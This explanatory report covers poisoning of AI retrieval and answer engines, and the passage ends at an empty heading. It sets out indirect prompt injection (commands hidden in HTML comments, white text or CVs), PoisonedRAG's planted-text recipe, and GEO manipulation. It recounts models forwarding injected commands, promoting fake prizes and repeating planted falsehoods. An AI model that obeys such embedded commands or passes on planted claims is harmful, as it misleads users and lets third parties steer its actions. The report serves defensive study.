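# Poisoning of AI retrieval: evidence of real use, and how much warning defenders get

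## How AI systems look things up, and who gains by planting text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, writes text from patterns it absorbed in training, which ends at a fixed date. Developers connect the model to a search system so that it can answer questions about current prices, recent news or a company's phone number. Retrieval is the step in which the system fetches outside text (web pages, files, saved notes) and gives it to the model. The model then answers from both the fetched text and its training, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An answer engine, such as Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity or ChatGPT search, is a search product that returns a written answer with links.

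Strangers write much of the text that these systems fetch. Retrieval poisoning means planting or altering text so that an AI system fetches it and then answers or acts as the planter wants. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, a fraudster might want people to call, a government might want its version of a war repeated, and a job applicant might want a good score from screening software. These systems have a very large audience. Fortune (2026) reported Google's figure of more than 2.5 billion users for AI Overviews in May 2026. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to the company's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

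### One question, step by step

A traveller with a cancelled flight might ask an answer engine for the airline's support number. Google describes the stages that follow in a guide for website owners, and other systems work similarly.

The model first turns the question into several searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. For the airline, these might cover the customer service line, the cancellation desk and refunds. Google then runs the searches on its ordinary Search index, using its ordinary ranking systems. Outsiders' text enters at this step because the index holds forum threads, review sites, video descriptions and new pages as well as the airline's own contact page.

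Search returns more text than the model will receive, so the software has to select. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how this works in three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Co-STORM joins the fetched text together and cuts it to 1,000 words for each turn of its research, while STORM allows 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to each part of the report. Often these systems have no full page to select from. Reddit blocks the simple requests they make, so by default they get only the snippet beneath the search result, which is about 25 words long, and one added sentence can take up much of it.

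The software then pastes the selected passages into the model's input, along with the developer's instructions and the traveller's question, and the model writes an answer with a phone number and a link. No step requires anyone to check the number with the airline. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells users to check important information in more than one place.

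Outsiders can write some of the text that AI systems fetch, and the share depends a good deal on the product. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions, deliberately favouring topics where people seek community advice, such as cancelling a subscription, restaurants and antivirus software. Sites where users write the content, chiefly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the addresses that the three open systems retrieved. Such sites also accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Google's commercial Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers ordinary searches, using browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in the AI summaries and 17% of those in the standard results, so by that measure the summaries were no more open to outsiders. But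 a summary merges competing pages that a reader would see side by side in a list of results.

### Two forms and three locations

Poisoning takes one of two forms. The first is a planted claim, a false or slanted statement that the system repeats as information. In the airline case, this would be a page that lists the attacker's phone number as the support line, contains no command to the model, and looks like any other contact page. Zhang and colleagues tested planted claims in their own software, without changing the live web. They added one sentence praising an invented restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's report then recommended the restaurant alongside real ones, citing the thread.

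Indirect prompt injection is poisoning in which someone hides commands to a model in text it will process while doing another person's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because the pasting step described above puts the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line in the same text, and the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. A database keeps commands separate from data, so programmers can guarantee that a customer's entry never runs as a command. David C therefore thinks it likely that developers will never fix this weakness the way they fixed the equivalent one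 in databases.

A planted claim succeeds when the model summarises its sources as it is meant to. Developers can train models against following injected commands, because a model has to depart from its normal task to follow one. But injected commands are more dangerous when the developer has given the system tools such as email or payments.

Either form can appear in three places. One is the open web, where anyone can publish and one page can reach everybody who asks. The hard part for the planter is getting a search engine to return the page. Zhang and colleagues note that this is hard enough to support a conventional search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer trade of writing or arranging web content so that answer engines cite or recommend it. It may be honest or deceptive. Google's guide says that mass-producing pages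 for every variant of a query, mainly to manipulate AI responses, breaks its spam policy.

The second location is an organisation's own documents, such as the policies, contracts and support tickets that its internal assistant searches. A planted text competes with fewer others there, but the planter needs a way to add it to the store. Most laboratory work on RAG poisoning assumes that access. The easy way to get it is to put the text in a CV, email or support ticket, because the organisation invites outsiders to send these.

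The last is an assistant's saved memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps its context over time, is one such product. Outsiders can rarely write to these notes directly. The assistant would have to copy planted text into them from a page or message, and the text could then affect answers long after the user had closed it.

Poisoning retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, sorts attackers by what they control. Those who control training data can insert samples into the text a developer uses to build a model, for instance by buying web domains that a published dataset points to. Those who control resources can alter documents or pages that a finished model takes in at runtime. Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer collects it and trains on it,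 but the effect then persists in the model's parameters even if the original page disappears. A poisoned page can affect retrieval as soon as a search index picks it up, and the effect stops when the page drops out of the index, unless an assistant has saved a copy. Under control of resources, NIST mentions only indirect prompt injection, but planting a claim requires the same access.

### What a planter can expect to earn

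Many possible attacks are rarely carried out. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, attributes this to cost. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes that for an attacker who wants money, the average gain must exceed the cost. The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include turning access into cash.

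For retrieval poisoning the condition can take this form:

expected gain = questions asked × chance that the planted text reaches the answer × share of users who act × gain per user who acts − cost

Fake support lines are a real fraud, but the figures in this airline example are invented. People ask for the airline's support number 100,000 times a month. The planted number appears in 1% of the answers, so 1,000 people see it, and 2% of them, or 20 people, call it. One caller in ten pays $300, so the planter takes in $600 a month before costs, an average of $30 per caller.

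| Change to the example | Monthly takings before cost |
| --- | --- |
| None | $600 |
| Planted text reaches 10% of answers | $6,000 |
| Planted text reaches 30% of answers | $18,000 |
| 1,000 questions a month instead of 100,000 | $6 |
| Planter earns a $2 commission per person who acts | $40 |

The first four terms are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the takings. Some can change more than others, and the planter can change only some of them.

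The chance that planted text reaches the answer has the most room to grow, and it is the term the planter works on directly. Zhang and colleagues split it into how often the system retrieves the altered text and how often the answer then mentions the planted item. With one altered page, Co-STORM retrieved the text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the item in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% overall. On a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the overall rate was 10%. The 10% and 30% rows in the table use those rates, but they overstate the average planter's success, because the researchers chose pages that the systems already fetched often and worked in a simulation where no moderator could delete anything. An airline's official contact page would also compete strongly with planted text on this question, which is a reason to keep the invented figure low.

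A planter cannot make more people ask about an airline, but can choose a question that many people ask in different words. Each open system fetched at least one user-written page for two or more different questions in at least ten of the 11 topic groups that Zhang and colleagues examined. Herley calls an attack "scalable" if its cost grows much more slowly than its number of targets. A web page fits this description because it costs the same whether ten people or ten thousand receive an answer built on it. The drawback, Herley adds, is that scalable attacks are highly visible and attract both defenders and imitators.

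The share of users who act on planted text depends on what it is meant to make them do. Pew Research Center found that users clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. That low rate limits how many visitors planted text can draw to a website, but a phone number or brand name can work without a click because users see it in the answer itself. Users ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one, though browsing records cannot show whether they believed what they read.

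Gain per user varies most between kinds of planter, and it is easy to overestimate. Herley points out that stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and thieves struggle to recruit people to move the money on. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. The operator of a fake support line likewise has to staff the phones, persuade callers and collect payments that banks won't reverse. Twenty calls a month would hardly cover the cost, so the operator would do better to plant numbers for many companies and spread the cost of the call centre over all of them. An ordinary business already has a call centre or doesn't need one, so even small gains may be worth having.

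Private document stores get fewer questions, but each can be worth more to an attacker. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who must spend effort on each victim can compete only by picking victims worth more than average, and only if that value is visible in advance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employees ask a company's assistant for a supplier's bank details 20 times a month, a false document reaches half the answers, 5% of those answers lead to a payment, and each payment is $20,000. The attacker would make $10,000 a month from 20 questions, before the cost of finding the company and getting the document in.

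Herley applies the profit condition only to attackers who want money. Political publishers don't need revenue, and a sponsor with other aims can keep paying for pages that almost nobody sees.

### Four levels of evidence

The formula gives reasons to expect poisoning in some places and not in others. Whether it happens is a matter of evidence, and the evidence comes in four levels:

- Demonstration: a public proof by researchers that an attack works, at least under test conditions.
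- Attempt: poisoned text found in the world and placed there for gain, whether or not it worked.
- Reach: the planted material appeared in the output of a deployed AI system.
- Harm: a person or organisation lost money, data or a fair decision because of the planted material.

There is an official precedent for keeping these apart. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used, and CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out what qualifies. A researcher's proof of concept does not qualify, and publishing one does not by itself mean that attackers will use it. CISA defines attempted and successful exploitation separately but admits both to the catalogue. Its definitions depend on someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, so they leave out planted claims, such as a false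 support number, because the person who publishes them runs no code on anyone's machine.

Whether poisoning is already happening has a different answer at each level, partly because different people can observe each one. Researchers produce dated demonstrations, and the time between a demonstration and the first use for gain is the warning defenders get. Anyone who scans the web can find attempts. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions to AI systems. Roughly 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Far more were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems or to expose automated visitors, so only part of the total counts as poisoning for gain. The instructions also worked poorly.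 In 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

Security companies sometimes describe attempted attacks in language that suggests they succeeded. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls indirect prompt injection "actively weaponized". Its main example is a scam advertisement whose page contained hidden commands meant to get the ad past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 also states that it knows of no confirmed instance in which such an attack beat a deployed ad-checking system, so the case is good evidence only of an attempt.

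To show that planted text reached users, someone has to question a live product and trace its answer back to that text. Intent needs separate proof. Google's AI Overviews once advised users to put glue in pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old joke from Reddit, which nobody had posted for gain. Harm is harder still to document, because a traveller who loses $300 to a fake support line may remember the call but not where they found the number.

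A single topic can have strong evidence of attempted poisoning and none of its effects. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of Reddit communities for medical supplements acknowledged that people were already posting material there to steer AI answers, and changed their moderation practices. Because moderators can see posts, their acknowledgment is evidence of attempts. The 10% rate in the team's own supplement test comes from a demonstration that used an invented compound and simulated searches. Neither finding shows how often the real posts turned up in a live product's answers, or whether anyone took a supplement because of them.

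## Laboratory demonstrations and their dates

Four papers, first posted online between February 2023 and June 2024, made the main forms of retrieval poisoning public. The researchers tested models that developers have since replaced, so most of the success rates are out of date, and newer tests are a better guide to current systems. The dates still matter because they show when defenders could first have known about these attacks.

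### Hidden commands, February 2023

Until 2023, "prompt injection" mostly meant a user typing commands into a chatbot to get around its developer's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone other than the user could do this by planting commands in text the chatbot retrieves. They named the attack indirect prompt injection.

The researchers used two main set-ups. One was a mock assistant built on OpenAI's models, with search, email and note-taking tools that returned material the researchers had prepared. The other was Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search product, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers wrote commands into HTML comments, which browsers don't display, and opened the pages from their own computer.

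Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. With a different page open, it denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In the mock assistant, a malicious email made the model forward the same commands to people in the user's address book. Another command made the model save part of the attack in its notes, and the attack took effect again in a new session when the user asked the assistant to read those notes.

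The team measured no success rates but wrote that their commands often worked on the first attempt. They planted nothing on the public web, to avoid affecting other users, so they never learned whether a search engine would have returned the text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) covers that step, using 11 standard document collections. For natural questions, the retrieval software never fetched malicious text that had not been adapted to the search.

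Greshake and colleagues' idea dates from February 2023, but some of their experiments are later. The current version of their paper includes tests on GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. They also mention people who were already putting instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages.

### Rewritten pages, November 2023

In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" and presented the practice as a way to help website owners. They collected 10,000 questions and saved the top five Google results for each. For each test question, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations from all five pages.

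The main measure was a page's share of the answer, counted in words and weighted towards the beginning. Each answer drew on five pages, so an unaltered page scored about a fifth, or 19.3%. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is the source of the often-repeated claim that GEO increases visibility by 40%.

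The methods used no commands, and a site owner could apply most of them honestly. But in one example, the rewritten page included an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement", and its visibility rose by 65.5%. Low-ranked pages gained the most. When the team added citations to all five pages at once, visibility rose by 115% for the page Google had ranked fifth and fell by 30% for the top page. This effect could help someone planting a page, because that page is unlikely to rank first.

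The team also tried the commercial engine Perplexity on 200 questions, and quotations raised the score from 24.1% to 29.1%. They couldn't choose which web addresses Perplexity read, so they uploaded the pages as files. They didn't test whether the rewriting would change a page's position in Google.

Later research has mostly weakened these claims. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested such methods on question answering and product recommendation, in three subject areas each, and found most of the methods largely ineffective. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a July 2026 survey, rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one set-up. It also warns that rewriting a page to make it more prominent in the generated answer can make a search engine less likely to retrieve it.

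### PoisonedRAG, February 2024

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out what a planted text must do to control the answer to a chosen question. The attacker picks the question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The planted text must then meet two conditions.

The retrieval condition is that the system fetches the text for the target question. In these experiments, a program called a retriever converted the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. It scored each text against the question and passed the highest-scoring ones, normally five, to the model. The other texts had no effect on the answer.

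The generation condition is that the planted text leads the model to give the target answer. Zou and colleagues tested this by giving a model only the planted text. They reasoned that if the model gave the target answer in that case, it would be more likely to give it when other texts were present.

These conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. The researchers therefore built each planted text from two parts:

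planted text = part that gets it fetched + part that gives the false answer

The researchers wrote the second part first. They had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words stating the false answer, checked whether it worked alone, and asked for another if it failed. This took one to three attempts on average. For the first part they used the target question, which requires no knowledge of the retriever. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can search automatically for wording that scores even higher, but this made little difference to the results.

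Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on three standard question sets. Each cell in the table shows the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by how often the model gave the target answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False passage only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
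| Both parts | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

Text containing only the question was always retrieved, but the attack almost never succeeded. The false passage alone did surprisingly well, because a passage on the right subject already resembles the question. On HotpotQA, adding the question was unnecessary.

These results came from PaLM 2, a Google model. Across eight models, including GPT-4, success ranged from 88% to 99% when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each question set, in databases of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The retriever passes only a tiny fraction of the database to the model, so on Natural Questions planted texts made up 96% of what the model received, and the prompt told the model to answer from the supplied texts. With a Wikipedia database of 21 million texts, the attack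 still succeeded 95% of the time on the same questions, so the size of the database offered almost no protection.

The number of planted texts among the five fetched mattered much more. When only one was planted, the attack's success rate fell to 48%, 54% and 44% on the three sets. With three planted, it was between 78% and 84%. These lower rates are more relevant to the open web, where an attacker can rarely plant all five texts.

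Simple defences helped a little. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Fetching 50 texts instead of five still left the rate at 41% on HotpotQA. A filter for unnatural writing failed because GPT-4 had written the poisoned passages in normal prose.

The scoring was slightly generous because it counted any response containing the target answer as a success. One response credited John Williams with the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", then named the real composer, and still counted. When people checked the Natural Questions answers, GPT-4's success rate dropped from 97% to 92%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) argue more broadly for separating answers that mention a false claim from answers that endorse it. They also found that defences sometimes produce the attacker's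 answer in unexpected places, which a single success rate does not show.

The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) plants only one text per question, which calls the correct answer outdated. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn tested this attack in May 2026 on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, using 921 questions for which the system could also find correct evidence. An ordinary RAG system received ten texts, one of them planted, and gave the false answer 81.9% of the time. The rate was 24.4% in a design where the model used code to search all the stored text on the topic. Both designs used the same model and answered about 92% of the questions correctly without an attack, so a developer can reduce the risk a good deal by changing the design, without waiting for a better model.

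Better models help. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five one-text attacks on eight models. No single attack was strongest on all of them, and the attacks lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, suggests a likely reason. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some planted claims that the older Claude Opus 4 had accepted, because it could refute them from its own knowledge or reasoning. Both models accepted other claims. A model may have learned who composed a famous musical, but it cannot use such knowledge to check a new phone number or a restaurant that someone has just invented.

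### Invented cameras, June 2024

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) moved closer to real use by testing commercial search products with pages on the live web. They filled 50 pages on their own site with invented cameras, books and news. Some pages included commands to recommend only that page's product, hidden in tiny white text on a white background.

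When Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, chose between two comparable invented cameras, it was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the one with the hidden command as the other. Without the attack, Copilot had recommended both every time, so the attack worked by making it recommend the rival less often. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden commands raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, just above the real cameras' 57.9%.

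Those numbers come from questions that told the search engine to look on the researchers' site, because the pages ranked too low for a normal search to find. The researchers acknowledged that real users rarely ask this way, and they did not study how to make a page rank highly. In a smaller test that didn't need such questions, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well, stating that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Perplexity repeated this claim when asked about the laboratory, and both Perplexity and Bing Copilot often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result. Ranking well was probably easier in this test than in most searches, because few pages compete for a university laboratory's name.

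Some attacks worked without hidden commands, so a filter that catches only commands would miss them. In some searches, greeting the AI system by name and praising the product was enough. When a chatbot could choose between add-on tools, wildly exaggerated claims in a tool's description led it to choose that tool.

Nestaas and colleagues reported the attacks to the companies in March 2024 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, Microsoft had acknowledged the problem and was building further protections.

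### Social-web pages, January 2026

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a test around the places where someone could hide a command on a forum or blog. Their 6,200 social-media-style pages used five hiding places, including invisible text, image descriptions and zero-width characters. They ran the pages through a complete RAG system with four openly available models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and counted how often the model followed the planted command.

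| Defences in use | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| None added | 24.9% |
| Remove hidden page elements | 13.1% |
| Clean up unusual characters | 21.3% |
| Both, and require a citation for every sentence | 4.7% |

Even the system in the first row had some defense, because its prompt included an instruction not to follow commands in fetched text. Each cleaning step worked mainly on the hiding methods it was designed to remove. Removing hidden elements cut the success rate of invisible text from 34.0% to 12.3% but hardly affected zero-width characters (23.2% to 23.0%). About half of the attacks that survived used commands in the visible body of the page, which cleaning programs are meant to keep.

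Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages. The attack success rate fell from 22.7% without defences to 4.3% with all of them. When they adapted the commands to be harder to stop, it fell from 28.9% to 5.4%. Page cleaning added about 3% to response time.

The models were small or already old by 2026, so 24.9% is probably too high for a leading commercial product. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) followed up 104 cases in November 2026 and confirmed no successful hijack even with their defence switched off, though 104 cases are too few to estimate a general rate. The social-web benchmark also measures only whether models obey commands. A false product review contains no command for these defences to remove, and requiring the model to cite sources would only add a citation to the review.

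### What the designs leave out

In every experiment the researchers gave the attacker some help in getting text to the model.

| First public | Work | How planted text reached the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Researchers opened the page themselves, or mock tools returned it |
| November 2023 | Aggarwal and colleagues | Researchers altered a saved copy of a page already in Google's top five |
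| February 2024 | Zou and colleagues | Researchers added it directly to the database |
| June 2024 | Nestaas and colleagues | Most questions told the search engine to use the researchers' site |
| January 2026 | Guo and Wei | Researchers included it in the collection to be searched |

Direct access is a fair assumption for an attacker who can already write to a company's document store. On the open web, a planted page must first rank high enough to be fetched. If it reached the five fetched results for one question in 50 (an invented figure) and then succeeded 48% of the time, as a single planted text did on Natural Questions, it would control about 1% of answers. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier GEO benchmarks for comparing rewrites only within a set of pages chosen in advance.

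These experiments also mostly lacked spam filters. Aggarwal and colleagues used pages that had passed Google's checks, but they never put the rewritten copies through those checks. Zou and colleagues' database had no such checks except in the tests of defences. Someone planting content on the real web may lose the page, or the whole site, to spam filters after one bad batch.

Timing also gets little attention. A text added to a laboratory database can be retrieved immediately, but a web page must first be visited and indexed by a search engine, and a moderator may delete it before then. The delay matters most for news and short-lived scams, and much less for a product review that can stay up for years.

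The planter also has to guess what people will ask. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most GEO methods start from a known question or from clues about it, and Zou and colleagues gave their attacker the question's exact wording. Their rewording test suggests that different phrasing alone is weak protection, but phrasing can still matter in a recommendation. Nestaas and colleagues found that Bing named only the attacker's camera in 36% of answers when the planted text closely matched the user's request, and in at most 9% otherwise. Query fan-out adds searches that the planter never sees. Someone planting a fake airline support number can predict those searches fairly well, but searches about cameras are harder to predict because a buyer might ask about price, weight, lenses or a trip to Iceland.

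## Tests on live AI search tools

In a live test, someone publishes false text on the open web, waits, and asks a commercial answer engine about it. Unlike in most laboratory experiments, the engine has to find the text itself. A successful test shows that planted text can reach users of a real product, but not that anyone plants it for gain.

Live tests can mislead people outside the research. Zhang and colleagues did not test manipulation of OpenAI's and Google's research agents because, as Search Engine Land reported, they would have had to publish altered content on the open web. Researchers who do publish such content usually choose harmless, invented subjects. These are also the easiest to poison, so live tests tend to make poisoning look easier than it would be on an ordinary question.

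### The hot-dog champion, February 2026

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, had heard that a blog post could change what AI tools tell other people. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes testing this on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he ranked himself first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

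The claim still worked on AI Overviews on 24 February, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026). A day later, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the article a deliberate fake. The answer also described the experiment, so Grok was probably drawing on news coverage of the hoax. That coverage may have been enough to correct the claim, without any action by the operator. But Grok was not among the products Germain had reportedly fooled, so this is not a before-and-after comparison.

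Lily Ray, a search-optimisation specialist, ran a similar test in January 2026 and described it in Search Engine Journal. Ray's blog post announced a Google ranking update that never happened and said Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews presented the update as fact within 24 hours.

PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* reports that another false claim about a Google update, which Ray found but had not planted, was still uncorrected months later. Ray's working theory is that automated sites copy such a claim from one another until an answer engine finds several pages that appear to confirm it. If so, deleting the original page alone would not remove the claim.

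### An invented protocol on ten engines, April 2026

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at Fudan University in Shanghai. They first asked ten AI search products 120 questions to see which websites each one cited. On average, about eight of a product's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

The team then posted 27 articles on nine publishing platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu, with one article on each of three topics per platform. The topics were an invented engineering method for spacecraft fuel tanks called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented split keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained distinctive false details, such as a made-up institute or statistic, so the researchers could tell whether an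 answer had used the article's content or only linked to it.

They collected 1,004 answers over seven days. The last two columns count answers from the day an engine first cited an article on that topic.

| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Answers with a planted detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 | 66 of 205 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 | 4 of 85 |
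| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 | 3 of 85 |

All four of the mainly English-language products (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) cited the protocol within the week. Of these, only Perplexity cited an article about programmers, and none cited the keyboard.

The engines sometimes cited the protocol articles without repeating the false content. Once Grok had started citing them, it included a planted detail in 53% of its answers, compared with 10% for ChatGPT and 6% for Google. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never included a planted detail. The "eight of ten engines" figure counts engines that cited the articles, so it overstates how many users would have read the false claims.

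The first citations took between 24 hours and more than five days. Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited the protocol on the first day, while ChatGPT took at least three. The researchers deleted every article after eleven days. Doubao kept citing the deleted protocol articles for the remaining four days of the test, and several other engines occasionally cited deleted articles. All ten operators received a report of the findings, and six, including those of ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity, acknowledged it and said they would consider it in future product work. Liu and colleagues mention no specific fix.

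They repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a soymilk shop, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one engine's answers. The exception was an aroma storage box, apparently because the engines misread its name. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a planted detail. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. Because the subjects were invented, the nine-in-ten success rate applies to questions that nobody else had answered.

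The choice of website mattered a lot. For five little-known travel destinations, the team published matched articles on a site the engines often cited and one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in every pair. The most successful of the less-cited sites needed 20 posts before an engine picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress site had no citations within a week despite 40 posts. Germain needed only one page on his own site, but no other page covered the question he was answering. Other people had presumably written about the travel destinations, which were real places, and this may explain part of the difference.

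Liu and colleagues also paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor put 13 posts online within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows that publishing can cost very little when a subject has no competition.

### Why questions with few sources are easy to capture

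Planted text must be retrieved and then influence the answer, as in the two conditions that Zou and colleagues set out for PoisonedRAG. Both are easier to meet when few sources address the question. If only one page on the web mentions the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a search for that name has little else to return, so the page doesn't need to outrank other pages.

When no one else has written about a topic, a single web page can be nearly all that the model receives, so it has no other account to compare the page with. Zou and colleagues' attack worked about twice as often when planted texts made up nearly all of the model's input as when only one text in five was planted. The model also learned nothing in training that could contradict the page. And someone who invents a name knows that people's questions will include it, which removes much of the guesswork about what they will ask.

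The topics that are easiest to capture are often ones nobody asks about. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's search-trend data for Germain's topic was a flat line. The number of questions asked in the expected-gain formula was therefore close to zero, so even a perfect success rate would earn almost nothing. Exceptions include the refund number of a small company and reviews of a product launched last week. Few pages may cover these, yet the people asking may be about to spend money.

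The hot-dog test shows that some engines find new pages quickly and will repeat a claim that only one source makes. It doesn't test how well they rank competing pages or weigh conflicting ones. Those steps protect answers to contested questions, where a planted page has to outrank established pages and the model then reads it alongside others that disagree.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they warn that the kind of question also varied by topic, so they cannot isolate the effect of existing coverage. The most informative case is the keyboard, which was as fictional as the protocol. The researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice about it, and many pages about real keyboards can help with that. This suggests that the amount of competing material matters more than whether the planted subject exists.

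An earlier experiment by Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation software, is easy to misread for the same reason. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, published conflicting stories about it, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost all of them used the fabricated third-party stories, even though an official FAQ denied them. Ahrefs presented this as AI choosing lies over truth, but the FAQ was also fictional. The test does show that AI platforms won't automatically favour a company's denial over other accounts, which is a concern for new businesses with little independent coverage.

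### Products and medical claims

Some tests have succeeded where real alternatives existed. China Central Television had an industry insider invent a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and use special software to write articles about it. The blogger aritang counts 11 articles published over three days, including eight fake expert reviews and two fake industry rankings. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days. The testers had asked for a health wristband without naming the invented one, so it had to compete with real products.

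Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions that ChatGPT also recommended a researcher's fake deodorant brand over real products. These cases show that planted content can sometimes get a fake product recommended. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because journalists have little reason to feature a fake product that no engine recommended. In the keyboard test, which includes the failures, three of ten engines cited the planted content.

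In June 2026, Lasso Security reported planting a fabricated medical claim on a normal-looking website, using ordinary GEO techniques and no hidden commands. The claim reached AI answers with a success rate of 98% in some cases, according to CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026). That figure is the top of a range, so it shouldn't be compared with the averages from the Fudan test. It would also be more worrying for a false claim about aspirin, which has to compete with decades of medical writing, than for one about an unheard-of supplement, which may face no competition. Lasso's test is still important because it covers health, which Liu and colleagues excluded from theirs, along with finance and politics, to avoid doing harm.

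### What the 99.78% figure measures

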